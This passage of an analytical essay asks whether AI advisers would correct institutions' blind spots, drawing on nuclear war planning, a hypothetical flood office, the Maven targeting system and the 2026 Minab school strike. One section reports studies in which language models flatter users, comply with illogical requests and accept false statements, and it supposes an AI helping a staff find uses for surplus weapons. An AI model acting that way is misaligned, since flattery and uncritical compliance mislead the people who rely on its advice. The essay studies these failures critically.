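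The plan in the last row comes from the same optimizer with a different objective, and it protects far more people than the old custom did. Even a small value per protected resident, anything over about $1,100 a year, would have put Millside's first section ahead of the Harbour's fourth. A better optimizer therefore increases the effect of both the office's mistake and any correction to the objective.

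The SIOP supports this argument less well than it appears to. Leaving fire damage out of the calculations made each weapon look weaker, which gave planners a reason to use more of them, whereas leaving out residents makes Millside look unimportant. In the flood office, the optimizer itself also causes the harm, while the best-supported criticism of SAC's computers is that they made judgments look authoritative. The history shows that an organization can follow a bad measure for decades, but not that better computing makes the measure worse.

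### An adviser that could object

Unlike SAC's programs, a language model has probably been trained on text about firestorms. In the flood office, it might point out that its own plan leaves a crowded district without a wall. If it did so reliably, the analogy would fail at its most important step.

Experiments give some reason for doubt. In *When Helpfulness Backfires* (2025), Shan Chen and colleagues gave five language models illogical requests. Some requests asked for a note telling people to switch from a brand-name drug to its generic equivalent because the brand had new side effects, although the two are the same drug. The models had the knowledge to spot the mistake, yet some complied every time. They refused more often when the prompt said they could refuse and reminded them to recall the facts first.

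Ivo Petrov, Jasper Dekoninck and Martin Vechev found a milder version of the problem in mathematics. For *BrokenMath* (2025), they altered competition problems so that the statements to be proved were false. GPT-5, the best model they tested, accepted the false statement 29 percent of the time.

Developers have since replaced those models, and newer ones may object more readily. But the flood office is a harder test in one respect, because its instruction, unlike a false theorem or a pointless change of drug, contains no error that a model can check. Preventing property damage is a legitimate goal, and the model would have to infer that the office would also want to hear about the residents.

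People may not reward a model for objecting to what they do. Myra Cheng and colleagues, in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than other people did. In two experiments, 1,604 participants rated the flattering answers as better and put more trust in the model that gave them. The participants were discussing personal conflicts, so the result may not transfer to an office with rules and supervisors. Still, an office that chose its software by staff satisfaction could easily end up with the model that objected least.

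It also matters whose intent the AI follows. Eisenhower worried about overkill, while General Power saw no need to change the method that produced it. The people who operated the machines were at the bottom of the SIOP's chain of guidance. An intent-aligned AI that served the president might have told him that the plan exceeded the Joint Chiefs' limits on fallout. One that served Power's staff might have told the staff, and then helped them find a use for the remaining weapons.

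### Maven and the school at Minab

The Maven Smart System is the best-known American system of this kind. Palantir, a data analytics company, built it to combine satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted communications. It classifies possible targets, recommends weapons and puts together strike packages. According to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026), Maven also uses Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, to rank targets by importance and draft legal justifications for strikes.

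Maven spread quickly. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that a first experiment by the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps in August 2020 did not go especially well. By 2022, 20 people in the corps could do targeting work that had taken 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Maven had 20,000 active users by 2025, and every American combatant command had licences by early 2026.

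On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Counts of the dead differ. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* gives more than 150, including at least 123 children. President Trump has said he does not think the United States was to blame. The Pentagon had not released its investigation by mid-October, so most of what outsiders know about the cause comes from unnamed officials.

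By their account, the error began in a database. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and the American target database still listed it as part of the compound. In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital tool. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) reported that this tool had no link to the target database, which dates from the 1980s and often has to be updated by hand. Analysts reviewed the building several more times, but no one corrected the entry.

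*US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) relays a CNN report that the Pentagon's target-development platform had general built-in alerts telling users to re-verify old information. Commanders set the alerts aside. Two of CNN's sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", according to the version of the story on KEYT, a local television station.

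Some staff apparently expected Maven to catch the problem. *Kako je 'veriga ubijanja' za vojaški cilj izbrala šolo*, a Slovenian summary of Bloomberg's investigation, reports that they relied too much on Maven to warn them if its inputs were outdated or contradictory. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the input data or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software was to blame. It later added functions that recheck the intelligence and look for reasons not to strike.

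Former military officials told the news site Semafor that people, not AI, were to blame, because people had maintained the outdated records. The Straits Times says the investigators listed over-reliance on AI among the contributing causes. Both can be right, since the old record put the school on the list and misplaced trust in Maven may help explain why nobody took it off. No published account shows that an AI system decided to attack the school, as The New Indian Express's *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* points out.

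Minab is an imperfect test of the analogy. The SIOP planners' formula had no term for fire, but the American military does have a category for schools, and the target database also holds the list of places not to strike. So the error was a wrong fact within a sound set of categories, which is usually easier to correct than a missing category. The order in which analysts updated their records looks more like a blind spot. According to Aydogan, they began with mobile and higher-threat sites, which left fixed sites such as the school largely unverified. That order suits a search for threats but gives little weight to what else a fixed building might contain.

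The alerts also show why the ability to object may not be worth much by itself. Much of the intelligence behind the war's opening targets was more than ten years old. Suppose 600 of 1,000 targets carried a warning about old intelligence. A commander who acted on every warning would have had to hold back most of the attack, and nothing in the warnings would have distinguished the school from the other 599 targets. A warning that the building had a playground and appeared on Google Maps as a school would have been much harder to ignore. A language model could write that kind of warning if it had access to the maps.

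### Speed and attention

More computing did not shorten the planning in Omaha, but speed seems to have mattered a great deal in Iran. The United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and commanders reportedly skipped the warnings because they were in a hurry. The staff that wrote SIOP-62 had about 300 people and four months to plan for roughly the same number of aiming points. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference in planning time, since many of the Iranian targets had been on file for years.

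The corps' own figures can show how staff size affects the time available for each target. If 20 people handle 1,000 targets in 24 hours without a break, each target gets about 29 minutes of one person's attention. With 2,000 people, it gets 48 hours. This is only an illustration, because nobody has published the size of the staff that prepared the Iranian targets, and in 2003 much of those 48 hours would have gone into copying data between systems. But when fewer people look at each target, there is less chance that somebody will notice a football pitch.

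Large staffs make such mistakes too. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco mention the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and of a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, both before Maven. They think AI could recognize patterns and anomalies that people miss. The military could also use the time it saves to check more targets instead of attacking more of them. Which it does depends on what commanders ask for. In February 2026 they evidently wanted targets, and CNN reported that the Central Command unit for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one.

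*Beyond Targeting* also gives a small example of how improving one part of a system can make a neglected part more important. The XVIII Airborne Corps can now direct its artillery so quickly that its guns will run out of ammunition unless the Army speeds up resupply too. The Army would notice a shortage immediately because the guns would stop firing, but Millside's residents have no comparable way to interrupt the flood office's work.

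### Final decisions

Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, wrote in March 2026 that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Officials often give this kind of assurance about military AI. The SIOP is a good reason to find it insufficient. People made every final decision about that plan too, but the staff had settled most of a president's options before he had to choose.

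Israel's Gospel system, which recommends buildings to attack, and its Lavender system, which identifies people, raise the same issue with much less time for each decision. For *Lavender* (2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine, Yuval Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers, who said the system had at one point marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, although they knew the system was wrong in roughly 10 percent of cases. At those rates, the list would contain about 3,700 mistakes, and officers could approve all of it in about 206 hours.

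The officers also said that commanders had decided how many civilian deaths were acceptable for each rank of militant. If so, people set the most consequential number and the software supplied the names, which fits the argument by analogy better than Minab does. However, the Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

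American plans for using AI with nuclear weapons also separate advice from decision. In October 2024 General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, said AI would help his command's leaders make decisions but must never make those decisions for them. The next month Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. The precedent applies most directly to Strategic Command, which took over the planning once done by the JSTPS. A rule about who orders an attack doesn't settle whether people or machines work out the options, and most of the SIOP's excess came from how the options were worked out.

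### Lindsay's argument about institutions

Jon Lindsay, a scholar of military technology, would look first at the organization around such a system. In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, he starts from the economics of prediction. Machine learning fills in missing information, such as the label for an image, tomorrow's weather or the next word in a sentence. As prediction gets easier, the good data and good judgment it depends on become more valuable. By judgment he means deciding which outcomes are better than others. A forecast can give the chance of rain, but whether to carry an umbrella also depends on how much you mind getting wet.

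Usable data and agreed goals both come from institutions. Standards, maintenance and access rules make data usable, and people in an organization have to agree on what they want. Lindsay therefore expects automation to work best where a task is already bureaucratic, such as logistics, personnel or intelligence analysis, and worst in the confusion of combat. He also expects armed forces that rely on AI to depend more on people, since somebody has to repair the systems, negotiate access to data and decide what to predict. Enemies will attack the data and try to move the fighting into situations the systems were not trained for.

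The evidence since he wrote supports much of this. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco are far more hopeful about military AI than he is, but they reach the same conclusion about data. They find that writing the software was the easier part in their two case studies, on ammunition and on planning air attacks. Much of the information is in slides and spreadsheets that each unit formats in its own way. At Minab, the crucial observation was in a system that the target database could not read. The system the corps used succeeded in a targeting process that the Army had already broken into steps.

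Lindsay applies eight conditions for successful machine learning, proposed by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, to wartime tasks. Peacetime nuclear planning fares differently on the same list. It has well-defined inputs and outputs and extensive digital records, and it requires no physical skill. It does badly on feedback, because nobody has seen whether a SIOP would do what its authors calculated. It may also fail the condition that some error is tolerable, which Lindsay doubts is true of nuclear operations. An institution could therefore automate this work early and with apparent success, and there would be no experience of war to contradict the results.

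He takes a related point from David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned from a panel advising on software for President Reagan's missile defence programme. Parnas argued that military software becomes reliable only because people keep fixing it in use. Programmers flew out to Navy ships by helicopter, and in Vietnam their debugging notes covered the walls of the trucks that carried the computers. A missile war might last 30 to 90 minutes, which leaves no time for such repairs, and nobody could test the system under realistic conditions beforehand.

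Lindsay's account limits the claim about obedient tools in two ways. First, he predicts that military AI will mostly disappoint, in which case it cannot enlarge an institution's framing very much. But he wrote before Maven reached every command, and its use in Iran makes his prediction look too pessimistic, at least for producing targets. Second, he assigns prediction to machines and says only people can exercise judgment. But a current language model can list what a flood plan leaves out and argue about how much each item should count. The model has no authority to settle the matter, but supplying the missing considerations is already a large part of judgment.

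### Feedback, secrecy and outside reviewers

Most institutions learn something from their failures, so the SIOP is an extreme case. Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States had hit the school, and Palantir changed its software afterwards. The flood office will likewise see any floods that happen. But an institution learns mainly about what it records. If Millside floods, the accounts will show a small loss because the houses there are cheap, and the office may conclude that it was right to build elsewhere.

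Secrecy makes this worse, as it did when the Joint Chiefs barred outside contractors from war games of current plans. In October 2026, the families in Minab and the American public were still waiting for the investigation. The Straits Times reported that Pentagon officials wanted to hold it back until after the November elections. Draft legislation in the House would require the Pentagon to give the Armed Services Committee the final report within 30 days of its completion.

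AI could make review much less work, both inside and outside such organizations. An automated comparison of the target database with public maps might flag a school for a person to check. The Los Angeles Times reported in June 2026 that the Pentagon had just introduced a similar AI effort. Kistiakowsky had three days of briefings in Omaha on the SIOP. A science adviser with the same clearance and a capable model could now recalculate every DGZ with fire included, or find out which weapons added least. If the adviser had the files, he would not need permission from the staff who wrote the plan.

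The best case for thinking that AI advice would correct blind spots begins with the range of research one model can draw on. Urban fire researchers in civil defence and the people who calculated blast damage for the Air Force worked in separate offices, but a model can use both literatures. It also has no service budget to protect or promotion to lose, and a staff could ask it for objections at every stage, which no human critic would have the patience to supply. The functions added to Maven suggest that a supplier can build in some of these advantages once a customer wants them.

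The history of the SIOP is a reason not to expect too much from a model that raises a neglected subject. Senior officials complained about the neglect of fire from the start, so a model that raised it would have repeated what others had already said. Thirty years later, Vice Admiral Colley still saw no need to measure it. Eden's organizational frame is a reason to expect this, since the frame shapes what people do with information as well as what they look for.

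AI advice should therefore help most where a fact is missing or nobody has noticed a gap, and least where the people in charge know about the gap and prefer to keep it. The Minab strike seems to have involved both situations. The commanders apparently never heard that the building was a school, but they knew their information was old. Amnesty International and Reuters identified the school from satellite images and its website, but they did so after the strike because only the military had the target list beforehand.
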